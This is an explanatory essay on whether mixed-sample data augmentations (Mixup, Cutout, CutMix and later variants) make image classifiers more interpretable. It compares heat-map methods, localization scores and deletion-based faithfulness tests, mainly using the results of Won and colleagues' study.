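# Does data augmentation such as Mixup, Cutout and CutMix make image classifiers more interpretable?

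## What the augmentations do and what "interpretable" can mean

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "dog" or "banjo". A convolutional neural network computes those scores by passing the picture through many layers of small filters, whose values it learns from labelled examples. Engineers have long used data augmentation to add variety to these examples. They flip, crop or resize each training picture at random, so the network rarely receives exactly the same input twice. The label stays the same because a flipped picture of a dog still shows a dog.

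Cutout, Mixup and CutMix, which date from 2017 to 2019, are rougher. Cutout blanks out a square of the picture, Mixup blends two pictures, and CutMix pastes a piece of one picture over another. Mixup and CutMix also split the label between the two classes. The resulting images look odd, but networks trained on them make fewer mistakes on ordinary photographs.

People want more than accuracy from a classifier. A doctor, for example, may want to know which part of a scan led a network to its diagnosis. There was some reason to hope that the new augmentations would help with this. DeVries and Taylor (2017), in *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout*, wanted networks to use the whole image instead of a few telling details, and Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, reported that their method helped networks locate objects as well as classify them. But Won,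 Bae and Kim (2023), in *Analyzing Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation on Model Interpretability*, concluded that training on mixed images makes a network less interpretable. How widely that conclusion applies depends on what each augmentation does to the training data and on what counts as interpretable.

### Blanking, blending and pasting

Cutout sets every pixel in a square to zero, at a new random place each time the image is used in training, and leaves the label unchanged. DeVries and Taylor were motivated by occlusion, where something blocks part of the object from view. Their first version masked the region where the network's features had responded most strongly, which tended to hide heads, legs and wheels. Placing the square at random worked just as well and was simpler, so they did that instead. They found that letting the square extend past the edge of the image was critical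 to good performance because, they argued, the network needs some examples in which most of the image is visible.

Mixup takes two training images, $x_i$ and $x_j$, and adds them pixel by pixel. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, define the new image and its label as

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j .$$

Here $y_i$ and $y_j$ are one-hot labels, which put all their weight on one class, and $\lambda$ is a mixing ratio between 0 and 1. If $\lambda$ is 0.7, a blend of a dog image and a cat image gets the label 0.7 dog and 0.3 cat. The aim is for the network's output to move in a straight line from one class to the other as the input does.

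The program draws a new $\lambda$ each time from a Beta distribution, $\mathrm{Beta}(\alpha,\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ controls how heavily the images are blended. With $\alpha = 0.2$, about two thirds of the draws lie within 0.1 of either end, so most blended images come almost entirely from one photograph. With $\alpha = 1$, every ratio is equally likely. On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, Zhang and colleagues, who invented Mixup, got their gains with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.4 and found that large values led to underfitting. Yun and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$ to train the Mixup network that Won and colleagues later examined, so that network was trained with much heavier blending than Mixup's inventors recommended for ImageNet.

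CutMix keeps the two images apart in space. Yun and colleagues objected to Cutout because blank pixels teach the network nothing, and to Mixup because the blends look unnatural and are ambiguous at every point. Their formula is

$$\tilde{x} = M \odot x_A + (1-M) \odot x_B, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_A + (1-\lambda) y_B ,$$

where $M$ is a mask of ones and zeros the size of the image and $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The mask is 0 inside a rectangle and 1 elsewhere, so image B fills the rectangle and image A the rest. For an image of width $W$ and height $H$, the rectangle measures $W\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ by $H\sqrt{1-\lambda}$, which makes its area the fraction $1-\lambda$ of the whole. Its centre can fall anywhere. If part of the rectangle lies outside the image, the program trims it and recomputes $\lambda$ from the area that remains.

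Mixup and CutMix can each combine a dog picture and a cat picture, both 224 pixels square (the usual input size for ImageNet networks), at a mixing ratio of 0.7. Mixup makes every pixel 70% dog and 30% cat, so a brightness of 200 in the dog picture and 100 in the cat picture becomes 170. CutMix takes a square with sides of $224 \times \sqrt{0.3}$, or about 123 pixels, from the cat picture and pastes it onto the dog picture. The square covers 30% of the area, so the label becomes 0.7 dog and 0.3 cat. If the centre of the square is 40 pixels from the left edge, about 21 pixels of its width fall outside the image. The visible part then covers about 25% of the image, and the label becomes roughly 0.75 dog and 0.25 cat.

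The ImageNet version of Cutout that Yun and colleagues trained blanks a square 112 pixels wide and leaves the label at 1.0 dog. The square removes at most 25% of the image. When its centre can fall anywhere, it lies wholly inside the image only a quarter of the time, and the average loss is about 19%. This is still a large mask for ImageNet. Its side is half that of the image, the same proportion DeVries and Taylor chose for CIFAR-10, which has 32-pixel images in ten classes. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, they got better results with a quarter of the side length, and they suggested that fine distinctions depend on small details that a large mask destroys.

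### Later variants, and which of them split the label

CutMix sets the label by how many pixels come from each image, regardless of what those pixels show. A patch from the corner of the cat picture may show only carpet, and the label still gives the cat its 0.3. In *SaliencyMix*, Uddin, Monira and colleagues (2020) worried that this would teach networks to treat backgrounds as signs of a class. Their method runs a saliency detector, an algorithm that estimates which parts of a picture catch the human eye, and cuts the patch from around the most eye-catching pixel. It then pastes the patch into the same position in the other image and again sets the label by area.

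According to *Survey* (2021), a review of image-mixing methods, RecursiveMix shrinks a mixed image from the previous training step and pastes it into the current image. A single picture can therefore contain several classes, each weighted in the label by its area. An extra loss term penalises the network if its prediction for the shrunken copy differs from its earlier prediction for the same image.

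*PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021), by contrast, keeps the label one-hot, because nothing it mixes in belongs to another class. In up to four rounds, it combines the training image, by addition or multiplication, with altered copies of itself or with pictures from a collection of 14,230 fractals and 4,700 feature visualisations. Feature visualisations are synthetic images that strongly activate some unit of a network. One successor, *S²-FracMix* (2026), confines the fractals to the salient parts of the image and also preserves the label.

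Mixup, CutMix, SaliencyMix and RecursiveMix split the label between classes, while Cutout and PixMix leave it unchanged. This matters for interpretability because most tests of a heat map track the network's score for a class. Training on one-hot labels teaches a network to push that score towards 1. Under Mixup with $\alpha = 1$, the larger of the two shares in a label averages only 0.75, so the network learns to give less confident scores. Those scores may then respond differently to a covered patch, even if the network uses the same parts of the object as one trained on one-hot labels.

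### Five ways to draw a heat map

An attribution map is a heat map that scores how much each region of an image contributed to a prediction. There are many methods for producing these maps, and no correct map to check the results against. The evidence on augmentation comes from five of these methods.

GradCAM uses the output of the last convolutional layer. In a network such as ResNet-50, this output is a stack of 7-by-7 grids, one for each learned feature. GradCAM weights each grid by how much the score for the chosen class would rise if that feature became more active, adds the weighted grids, and keeps only the positive values. Each cell corresponds to a 32-by-32-pixel block of the image, so GradCAM maps look like soft blobs.

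Information Bottlenecks for Attribution (IBA) adds noise to the network's internal feature maps. It searches for the noise pattern that hides as much information as possible while preserving the prediction, and gives high scores to regions that must be kept free of noise. The parameter β sets the trade-off between hiding information and preserving the prediction. Won and colleagues set it to 10 in their preprint.

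The remaining three methods start from the gradient, which measures how much the class score would change if a single pixel changed slightly. Raw gradient maps are speckled and hard to read. SmoothGrad makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, and averages their gradients, which cancels much of the speckle.

Integrated Gradients begins at a reference image $x'$, often plain black, and moves in small steps to the real image $x$. It collects the gradient of the class score $f$ along the way and gives pixel $i$ the value

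$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt .$$

With this definition, the values assigned to the pixels add up to the network's score for the real image minus its score for the reference.

Guided Backpropagation also computes a gradient, but as it moves backwards through the layers, it discards every negative signal at the units that pass on only positive values. The result is a sharp picture, usually full of edges and textures. This sharpness can be misleading, and Won and colleagues caution that a good map should not simply trace an object's outline regardless of the real evidence for the decision.

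Attribution methods respond to different properties of a network, and the training itself can distort some of their results. Zhang and colleagues measured smaller gradients in a Mixup network than in an ordinary one on blends of training images. Two networks' gradient maps could therefore differ partly because their outputs change at different rates, and not only because the networks use different image regions. A result that holds for GradCAM, IBA and the gradient methods deserves more trust than one that relies on a single method.

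### Three things people mean by "interpretable"

In the first sense, a network is interpretable if its attribution maps highlight what a person would point to, which makes the maps easy to follow. Annotators draw a box around the object in each photograph, and a network does well if its maps fall inside the box.

A map is faithful if it reflects what the network relies on, regardless of where people think the object is. One can test this by covering parts of the image. Covering regions the map marks as important should lower the score sharply, while covering those it marks as unimportant should hardly change it.

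The third meaning concerns the network's internal units. Some units become active whenever an image contains a particular thing, such as a wheel, a patch of wood or the colour red. If many units match concepts that people have names for, we may be able to describe in words how the network works. Researchers check for a match by comparing the area of the image where a unit is strongly active with the area that a labelled concept occupies.

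The same network can do well on faithfulness and the concept test but badly on agreement with people. Suppose a network has learned to recognise boats by the water around them. In one photograph, the boat fills a quarter of the frame. The network's score for "boat" is 0.9 when the water is visible and 0.1 when the water is covered, whether or not the boat is covered too. A map that puts 90% of its weight on the water is highly faithful, but it agrees very poorly with people because at most 10% of its weight can lie inside the box around the boat. A second map that traces the hull would agree better with people but misrepresent how the network makes its decision. The network could also do well on the concept test, because it may well have a unit that responds only to water.

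A network may use the hull to recognize a boat but carry that information in a pattern spread over hundreds of units, none of which matches a named part of a boat. Its saliency maps can be faithful and fall on the object, but the concept test will find nothing.

A poor agreement score can mean either that the map is wrong about the network, or that the map is right and the network uses the background. In the second case, the map would help someone looking for faults in the network. This is a reason to read the agreement scores together with the faithfulness scores, and not to combine the three criteria into one grade.

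Some researchers who study adversarial robustness (resistance to tiny changes designed to fool a network) instead call a model interpretable if its attribution maps look like the input image. Won and colleagues consider that definition very limited. They also concede that their own criteria are automatic and that they did not ask people whether the explanations help them, which they consider an important form of assessment. An automatic score can replace such a study only to the extent that it predicts what people can do with the explanation.

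### The networks behind the main evidence

The study by Won and colleagues exists in two versions with different contents. In the 2023 preprint, they compare a baseline model, trained with only flips, crops and resizing, with networks trained with Cutout, Mixup, CutMix and SaliencyMix. They use two attribution methods, GradCAM and IBA, and apply all three criteria. They report that mixed-sample augmentation lowers interpretability on every criterion, and that CutMix and SaliencyMix are the worst cases.

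The later version, published in the journal *Neural Networks*, adds RecursiveMix and PixMix, tests on CIFAR-10, and a transformer, a type of network that treats an image as a sequence of patches. It uses all five attribution methods and includes experiments that separate the effect of mixed images from that of mixed labels. But it drops Cutout and leaves the concept test for future work, so any evidence the study offers on Cutout or concepts comes only from the preprint. The loss of Cutout is a pity because it was the only method in the comparison that damaged images without mixing anything into them.

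Both versions focus on ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers and about 25.6 million parameters. The table gives its ImageNet accuracy, which is the share of validation images for which the top-scoring class is correct.

| Training method | Change to the image | Label | Accuracy (%) | Version of the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Flips, crops, resizing | One-hot | 76.32 | Both |
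| Cutout | Blank square | One-hot | 77.07 | Preprint |
| Mixup | Weighted sum of two images | Split by mixing ratio | 77.42 | Both |
| CutMix | Patch from a second image | Split by area | 78.60 | Both |
| SaliencyMix | Patch from the salient part of a second image | Split by area | 78.74 | Both |
| RecursiveMix | Shrunken earlier mixture | Split by area | 79.20 | Journal |
| PixMix | Fractals, feature visualisations or altered copies | One-hot | 77.40 | Journal |

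For the preprint, Won and colleagues used networks released by Yun and colleagues and by Uddin and colleagues rather than training their own, so each method is represented by a single trained network. (SaliencyMix's poor result goes against the interest of Sung-Ho Bae, who is an author of both the SaliencyMix paper and the interpretability study.) Training ran for 300 epochs, or full passes through the data, in batches of 256 images. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, started at 0.1 and fell to a tenth of its value after epochs 75, 150 and 225. For RecursiveMix and PixMix, the schedule rests on Won and colleagues' account, though *S²-FracMix* quotes a PixMix error of 22.6%, which fits the accuracy in the table.

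Training every network on the same schedule is mostly fair for comparing accuracy, but it may affect the heat maps. Yun and colleagues chose 300 epochs because Cutout, Mixup and CutMix need longer to converge than the baseline. Zhang and colleagues had already trained ResNet-50 for 90 and for 200 epochs. The longer training lowered the error from 23.3% to 22.1% with Mixup, but without Mixup the error went from 23.5% to 23.6%. Yun and colleagues saw something similar when their baseline began to overfit after the learning rate dropped at epoch 150 and its validation error crept up. Their accuracy results don't show this rise because they reported the best accuracy each network reached during training. If the released baseline comes from late in its run, it was already past its best while the CutMix network was still improving, and part of any difference between their heat maps could come from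 that.

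## Do the heat maps fall on the object?

The first published measurements favoured CutMix. Yun and colleagues tested it on weakly supervised object localization (WSOL), where researchers take a network that has learned only from class labels and use it to draw a box around the object. They made heat maps with class activation mapping (CAM), the forerunner of GradCAM, which weights the last layer's feature grids by the classifier's own weights for the chosen class. They kept the parts of each map above 15% of its peak, took the largest connected region and drew the tightest box around it. To compare that box, $P$, with the annotators' box, $B$, they divided the area the two share by the area they cover together:

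$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|P \cap B|}{|P \cup B|} .$$

This ratio, the intersection over union, is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap. An image counted as a success if the ratio was above 0.5 and the network predicted the right class. Yun and colleagues tested ResNet-50 and VGG, an older convolutional network, on ImageNet and on CUB, a set of more than 11,000 photographs of 200 kinds of bird. The table gives the percentage of successes.

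| Training method | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | CUB, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, VGG | CUB, VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 46.3 | 49.4 | 42.7 | 37.1 |
| Mixup | 45.8 | 49.3 | 42.5 | 41.7 |
| Cutout | 46.7 | 52.8 | 43.1 | 44.8 |
| CutMix | 47.3 | 54.8 | 43.5 | 52.5 |

CutMix scored highest in every column. With ResNet-50, it beat the baseline by about 1 point on ImageNet and 5.4 points on the birds. Yun and colleagues had expected a gain because pasted patches, like Cutout's blank squares, make the network use the whole object. They thought Mixup's ambiguous blends make it rely on the few most distinctive parts.

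The figure that explains CutMix in the CutMix paper shows maps for a Saint Bernard and a miniature poodle in images altered by each method. All the maps come from one ordinary ResNet-50, so they don't show the effect of training with CutMix. Uddin and colleagues compared networks trained with the different augmentations on a few random validation photographs. They concluded that SaliencyMix guides the network to focus precisely on the target object, but gave no WSOL score. *ContextMix* (2024), which proposes a rival augmentation, describes CutMix's maps less favorably, as focused on specific areas of the object. There are too few example maps to establish which description is right.

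Object detectors offer some further support. Yun and colleagues used each classifier as the starting point for a detector, Faster R-CNN, which they then trained on bounding boxes. Starting from the CutMix network raised the detection score (mean average precision, out of 100) from 75.6 to 76.7, while starting from the Mixup network lowered it to 73.9. In a similar experiment, Uddin and colleagues got 76.7 for the baseline, 78.0 for Mixup, 78.3 for CutMix and 78.5 for SaliencyMix, so Mixup helped there too. CutMix's features therefore seem useful for finding objects once a detector has learned from boxes. This is weaker evidence about the original classifier's heat maps, because the extra training changes the network.

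### Testing the CutMix gain more fairly

A network can raise its WSOL score by classifying more images correctly, even if its boxes are no better. Dividing the localization score by the classification accuracy gives roughly the share of correctly classified images that also get a good box. On ImageNet, this share is 60.7% for the baseline and 60.1% for CutMix, using the accuracies of 76.3% and 78.6% from the classification tests. The estimate is rough because Yun and colleagues modified the networks for the WSOL test, to get finer maps, and trained them for another 20 epochs. Still, better classification could account for the whole ImageNet gain.

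In *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020), Choe, Oh and colleagues re-tested CutMix and four other methods said to improve on plain CAM. Choe, Oh and their colleague Sanghyuk Chun had also worked on CutMix, so they had no obvious reason to be biased against it. The team objected to fixed thresholds such as 15% because the best threshold depends on the data and the network. They also objected that researchers had tuned their methods with different amounts of box annotation, sometimes on the test images themselves.

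Their replacement score, MaxBoxAcc, drops the requirement to predict the right class. It uses the map for the true class, tries every threshold $\tau$, and reports the best result that a single threshold achieves over all $N$ images:

$$\mathrm{MaxBoxAcc}(\delta) = \max_{\tau} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\mathrm{IoU}\big(P_n(\tau), B_n\big) \ge \delta\right].$$

Here $P_n(\tau)$ is the box drawn from image $n$ at threshold $\tau$, and $\delta$ is the overlap needed for success, usually 0.5. Choe and colleagues chose each method's settings from 30 random combinations, using a small set of annotated images separate from the test set. In the extended version of the study, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), they recommend MaxBoxAccV2, which averages the results for $\delta$ = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

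CutMix's advantage disappeared in the MaxBoxAccV2 results, which the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reproduces. With a ResNet, plain CAM scored 63.7 on ImageNet and CutMix scored 63.3. On the birds, where CutMix had gained 5.4 points in 2019, plain CAM scored 63.0 and CutMix 62.8. Over three datasets and three architectures, plain CAM averaged 61.2 and CutMix 60.9, which put CutMix second of the six methods.

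The bird results are also unstable. In *Constrained Sampling for Class-Agnostic Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2022), the CutMix ResNet scores 67.8 on the original MaxBoxAcc, 5.4 points below plain CAM's 73.2. Yet *ContextMix* reports 73.3 for CutMix on the same metric and dataset. Part of the instability may come from the metric's all-or-nothing cut-off. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) points out that a box with 49.9% overlap earns no more than one with 1%, so small shifts around the cut-off can change the total considerably. Because results vary this much between set-ups, the original gain on birds is weak evidence that CutMix improves localization. I expect a fair test would show little difference.

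### The reversal in Won and colleagues' study

Won and colleagues got worse results for the augmented networks by scoring the heat map itself instead of a box drawn from it. They used two scores. The energy-based pointing game (EnergyPG), which comes from *Score-CAM* (2019), is the share of the map's total attribution that lies inside the annotators' box. If $L_{ij}$ is the attribution at pixel $(i,j)$, then

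$$\mathrm{EnergyPG} = \frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in B} L_{ij}}{\sum_{(i,j)} L_{ij}} .$$

A useless map that gives every pixel the same value scores 0.30 on EnergyPG when the object's box fills 30% of the image, so EnergyPG values can be interpreted only relative to the object's size.

The effective heat ratio (EHR) comes from *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021). It sets a series of thresholds $\lambda$ at the quantiles of the map, from one that keeps almost every pixel to one that keeps only the brightest. At each threshold, it divides the attribution inside the box by the number of pixels above the threshold anywhere in the image:

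$$\mathrm{EHR}(\lambda) = \frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in B} L_{ij}}{\big|\{(i,j) : L_{ij} > \lambda\}\big|} .$$

The final score is the area under the curve of these ratios. EHR depends on the map's overall brightness. Halving every value in a map halves EHR but leaves EnergyPG unchanged, so researchers need to scale all the maps the same way to compare networks fairly.

The preprint gives both scores for GradCAM and IBA.

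| Training method | EnergyPG, GradCAM | EHR, GradCAM | EnergyPG, IBA | EHR, IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.566 | 0.486 | 0.645 | 0.453 |
| Cutout | 0.544 | 0.471 | 0.575 | 0.417 |
| Mixup | 0.541 | 0.479 | 0.619 | 0.412 |
| CutMix | 0.528 | 0.466 | 0.570 | 0.417 |
| SaliencyMix | 0.524 | 0.467 | 0.561 | 0.413 |

The baseline had the best score in every column. Cutout doesn't mix images, yet under IBA it lowered EnergyPG almost as much as CutMix did, which suggests that mixing alone doesn't explain the drop.

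The journal version averages the scores over five attribution methods. Mean EnergyPG was 0.559 for the baseline, 0.530 for RecursiveMix, 0.524 for PixMix, 0.500 for CutMix, 0.489 for Mixup and 0.476 for SaliencyMix. Mixup lowered mean EHR less than it lowered EnergyPG, from 0.326 to 0.308. PixMix, which keeps one-hot labels, lowered EnergyPG by 0.035, about half as much as Mixup did.

SaliencyMix's last place is surprising because it takes its patches from the salient part of the image. If background patches were the main reason CutMix's maps stray from the object, SaliencyMix should have done better than CutMix. It did worse in the journal version and on three of the preprint's four measures.

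### Wider maps, on and off the object

Won and colleagues explain the drop by the width of the maps. The augmented networks put more attribution on the object, as Yun and colleagues had hoped, but also more on its surroundings. In one of the preprint's examples, the baseline's map has a total attribution of 3,855 units, with 3,475 inside the box. For the same photograph, an augmented network's map has 7,140 units, with 5,137 inside. Attribution rose by 1,662 units inside the box and 1,623 outside it, so EnergyPG fell from 0.90 to 0.72. The overlap between the WSOL box and the true box still rose from 0.47 to 0.86, because the wider map filled the true box better.

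In an ordinary photograph, some of that spillage may occur because the classifier really does use the background. Won and colleagues also used BAM, a synthetic dataset of objects pasted onto scenes. Each kind of object appears in many kinds of scene, so the scene gives little help in recognising the object. Attribution that lands on the scene is then more likely to be a false positive, a high score for a region that did not matter. From all their experiments, Won and colleagues conclude that mixed-sample augmentation increases both false positives and false negatives, which are low scores for regions that did matter.

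However, CutMix and SaliencyMix networks train on pictures much like these test images with pasted objects, so they may respond to the scene because they learned to look for two classes. In that case, attribution on the scene would accurately reflect how the networks classify these images, and the test would exaggerate how far their attribution strays from the object in ordinary photographs.

### How two scores can disagree about one map

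A small example shows why WSOL and EnergyPG can rank networks differently. Suppose the object's box is 4 by 4 pixels, and two heat maps are nonzero only in a 6-by-6 square around it. The first map is 1.0 at the 16 pixels inside the box and 0.2 at the 20 pixels in the ring around it. The second is 0.2 inside the box and 1.0 in the ring.

At a threshold of 15% of the peak, both maps keep the whole 6-by-6 square. Their WSOL boxes are identical, and the overlap with the true box is $16/36 = 0.44$ in both cases. The EnergyPG scores are far apart:

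$$\frac{16 \times 1.0}{16 \times 1.0 + 20 \times 0.2} = 0.80, \qquad \frac{16 \times 0.2}{16 \times 0.2 + 20 \times 1.0} = 0.14 .$$

Won and colleagues use a similar pair of maps to argue that WSOL is unsuitable for judging interpretability, because it depends on a map's outline and not on the values inside it. This criticism is fair for a fixed low threshold, but it applies less to the re-test by Choe and colleagues, who looked for the best threshold. If the threshold rises to 30%, the first map's box shrinks to 4 by 4 pixels and its overlap becomes 1.0. The second map's box still follows the outside of the ring, so its overlap stays at 0.44.

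EnergyPG has the opposite weakness, because a faint haze over a large background can outweigh a bright object. Suppose an object fills 20% of the image, with an attribution of 1.0 on the object and 0.20 everywhere else. EnergyPG is then $0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.20) = 0.56$. If the haze rises to 0.25, the score falls to 0.50. That drop is about the size of CutMix's average loss, and a person comparing the two maps would probably not notice the difference. Won and colleagues say that their result does not show a loss of localization ability. They read it as a sign that the features the network relies on are less consistent with the ones people use, but a slightly brighter haze would produce the same drop.

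The two sets of results conflict less than they first appear to. The CutMix network's maps can cover more of the object and still have a smaller *share* of their attribution on it. Yun and colleagues' WSOL networks also had modifications and extra training, so they were not the same classifiers that Won and colleagues tested.

### How much depends on Guided Backpropagation

The journal version averages results equally across five attribution methods, but the size of the effect differs between methods. The table compares the baseline with Mixup on ImageNet.

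| Attribution method | EnergyPG, baseline | EnergyPG, Mixup | EHR, baseline | EHR, Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 0.549 | 0.530 | 0.484 | 0.477 |
| IBA | 0.637 | 0.608 | 0.449 | 0.404 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.494 | 0.485 | 0.255 | 0.272 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.465 | 0.420 | 0.187 | 0.272 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.651 | 0.403 | 0.254 | 0.114 |
| Average | 0.559 | 0.489 | 0.326 | 0.308 |

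Mixup has a lower EnergyPG than the baseline in every row, so the direction of the effect does not depend on a single attribution method. Its size does, because Guided Backpropagation has a gap of 0.248 and accounts for about 70% of the average difference, while the other methods have gaps of at most 0.045. Won and colleagues do not report averages without Guided Backpropagation, but they can be calculated from the published scores. Leaving it out shrinks Mixup's EnergyPG gap from 0.070 to about 0.025 and CutMix's from 0.059 to about 0.032, and it puts RecursiveMix above the baseline on EHR.

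Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random values and compared the heat maps before and after. They randomised the whole network at once, then cumulatively from the output layer down, and then each layer alone. A map that explains what the network has learned should change when the learned weights are replaced. GradCAM and plain gradients passed this check. Guided Backpropagation's maps hardly changed when the upper layers were random, even though those layers combine edges and textures into evidence for a class.

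*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the check's outcome depends partly on the task, and it describes custom tasks on which guided and ordinary backpropagation do equally well. Guided Backpropagation also can't be entirely unaffected by training, because it gave the baseline and the Mixup network very different scores. Those scores may reflect a real difference in the networks' early layers, which detect edges and textures. But that would be weak evidence that the Mixup network uses the wrong part of the image to recognize dogs. I think the averages that exclude Guided Backpropagation are the better guide, and they show a small loss.

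The table's EHR of 0.272 for Mixup with Integrated Gradients also looks wrong. It is identical to Mixup's SmoothGrad value and may be a copying error. The baseline scores 0.187 with Integrated Gradients, and five other ResNet-50 networks in the study's later experiments, on mixed labels and label smoothing, score between 0.163 and 0.181. If the true value is about 0.17, Mixup's average EHR would be 0.287 instead of 0.308, and it would trail the baseline by twice as much. If Guided Backpropagation is left out of the average, Mixup beats the baseline by 0.356 to 0.344 with the reported value but loses by 0.331 to 0.344 with 0.17.

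Won and colleagues found a similar drop in a vision transformer fine-tuned with TokenMixup, a version of Mixup for transformers. Mean EnergyPG over four attribution methods was 0.432 for the baseline and 0.405 with TokenMixup's horizontal and vertical forms combined. Unlike in the ResNet-50 result, most of the drop came from GradCAM, which fell from 0.501 to 0.415 and accounted for about four fifths of the difference. Guided Backpropagation barely changed (0.363 and 0.365). The TokenMixup networks were also fine-tuned for 30 epochs beyond the baseline's published weights, so the extra training could have contributed to the drop.

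### What a box can show

Even a perfectly measured drop in EnergyPG would be limited evidence that the heat maps fall less on the object, because the annotators' boxes are crude outlines. A box around a banjo, for example, includes much of the background behind the neck. *Score-CAM* notes that scoring maps against the object's exact outline would be more accurate.

Background can also be better evidence for a class than some parts of the object are. Choe and colleagues give the example of ducks, which people usually photograph on water. Geese and swans also have webbed feet, so feet may be weaker evidence of a duck than water is. If 80% of patches showing open water come from duck pictures, but only 50% of patches showing webbed feet do, a map that scores each patch by how strongly it indicates "duck" will give water 0.8 and feet 0.5. Any threshold low enough to include the feet also includes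 the water. Choe and colleagues prove that thresholding such a map can recover the object exactly only if every part of the object is at least as strong a sign of the class as every part of the background. When this condition fails, even a network that has learned the statistics of its training data perfectly will get a poor localization score. Choe and colleagues suggest adding pictures of water without ducks, which would make water a weaker sign.

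An augmentation could therefore lower EnergyPG by teaching a network to use informative surroundings that the baseline overlooks. This might partly explain why the augmented networks are more accurate. It might also make them less reliable when an object appears in unusual surroundings, such as a duck in a car park. EnergyPG does not distinguish between these helpful and harmful effects.

Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, found a case where localization improved without a clear improvement in faithfulness. They trained ResNet-50 networks to distinguish three kinds of brain tumour in 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. Some of the networks had an extra training objective to make the GradCAM map change in the same way as the scan when the scan is flipped or cropped. This objective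 raised the share of attribution inside the tumour outline (the same quantity as EnergyPG) from 11.2% to 18.0%, and the share of slices where the map's brightest point fell inside the tumour from 27.2% to 36.0%.

Of three faithfulness scores, which are measured by adding or removing parts of the image, one improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. Akter and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that parts of the scan outside the tumour partly predict its type in this dataset. For pituitary tumours, both versions of the network were right more than 94% of the time, with less than 6% of their attribution on the tumour. A radiologist would want to know this, and a training method that only moved the heat map onto the tumour would hide it. The study covers one dataset, one architecture and one random seed, and it did not test Mixup or CutMix, so we can't infer from it whether the networks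 with lower EnergyPG in Won and colleagues' study also have less faithful maps.

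## Do the heat maps show what the model uses?

Researchers use a deletion test to check whether a heat map reflects what a network relies on. They divide the image into small square cells and rank them by their attribution in the map. They then cover the cells one at a time in that order with a constant colour, such as the average pixel value, and run the network again after each step. The resulting curve shows how the score for the predicted class falls as more of the image is covered.

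Researchers can cover the highest-scored cells first, in which case the network's score should drop sharply early on if the map is faithful. They can also start with the lowest-scored cells, an order known as least relevant first (LeRF), and the network's score should then stay high until near the end. For the network that recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map would give the sky and the hull the lowest scores, so they would be covered first, and the network's score would stay near 0.9 until the test reached the water. The area under the LeRF curve, on a scale from 0 to 100, measures how high the network's score stayed during the test. Won and colleagues chose LeRF because the cell whose removal causes the steepest early drop is not necessarily important.

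The test works well for comparing two maps of the same network, but much less well for comparing two networks, because some networks' scores fall less than others' when parts of the image are covered. Suppose the maps of networks A and B are both random noise. Network A loses most of its score once a tenth of the image is covered, while network B keeps most of its score until half is covered. Network B gets the larger area, although neither map contains any information.

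Augmentation can change how well a classifier tolerates missing parts of an image. Yun and colleagues blanked out either a central square in ImageNet validation images or everything outside it, varying the square's side from 0 to 224 pixels. Cutout and CutMix made ResNet-50 much more tolerant of both kinds of covering, while Mixup helped only slightly. CutMix did nearly as well as Cutout, even though its training images contain no blank areas.

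### Inter-Model Deletion

To remove this advantage, Won and colleagues proposed a score called Inter-Model Deletion. It uses a second curve, made without the map, as a measure of how well the network tolerates covering:

1. Divide the image into cells and average the attribution in each. The cells are 7 pixels wide on ImageNet, so a 224-pixel image has 32 × 32 = 1,024 of them. On CIFAR-10 they are 2 pixels wide, which gives 256.
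2. Cover the cells from the lowest-scored to the highest-scored and record the network's score after each step. This is the LeRF curve.
3. Cover the cells again in random order (RaO), ignoring the map. Use five random orders per image and average the results.
4. Subtract the RaO curve from the LeRF curve and take the area between them.

If $f$ is the network's score for the class and $x^{i}$ is the image after $i$ of its $N$ cells have gone, the result on a 0–100 scale is

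$$\text{Inter-Model Deletion} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[f\big(x^{i}_{\mathrm{LeRF}}\big) - f\big(x^{i}_{\mathrm{RaO}}\big)\Big].$$

A random map should score about zero, however tolerant the network is, because its LeRF order is another random order. This solves the problem of networks A and B. The table gives the journal version's averages over five attribution methods.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
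|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 27.53 | 52.13 |
| Mixup | 12.15 | 49.76 |
| CutMix | 15.69 | 46.16 |
| SaliencyMix | 17.96 | 45.82 |
| RecursiveMix | 19.48 | 52.63 |
| PixMix | 24.26 | 48.85 |

On CIFAR-10, the baseline scores higher than every augmented network, and even its lead over PixMix is statistically significant (p < 0.001). On ImageNet, RecursiveMix scores slightly higher than the baseline, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.227). The baseline's lead over Mixup, in third place, is significant. These tests account for variation between images, but not for how much the score might change if the same network were retrained.

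Won and colleagues take the lower scores as evidence of false negatives, because covering regions that a map wrongly marks as unimportant lowers the score too early.

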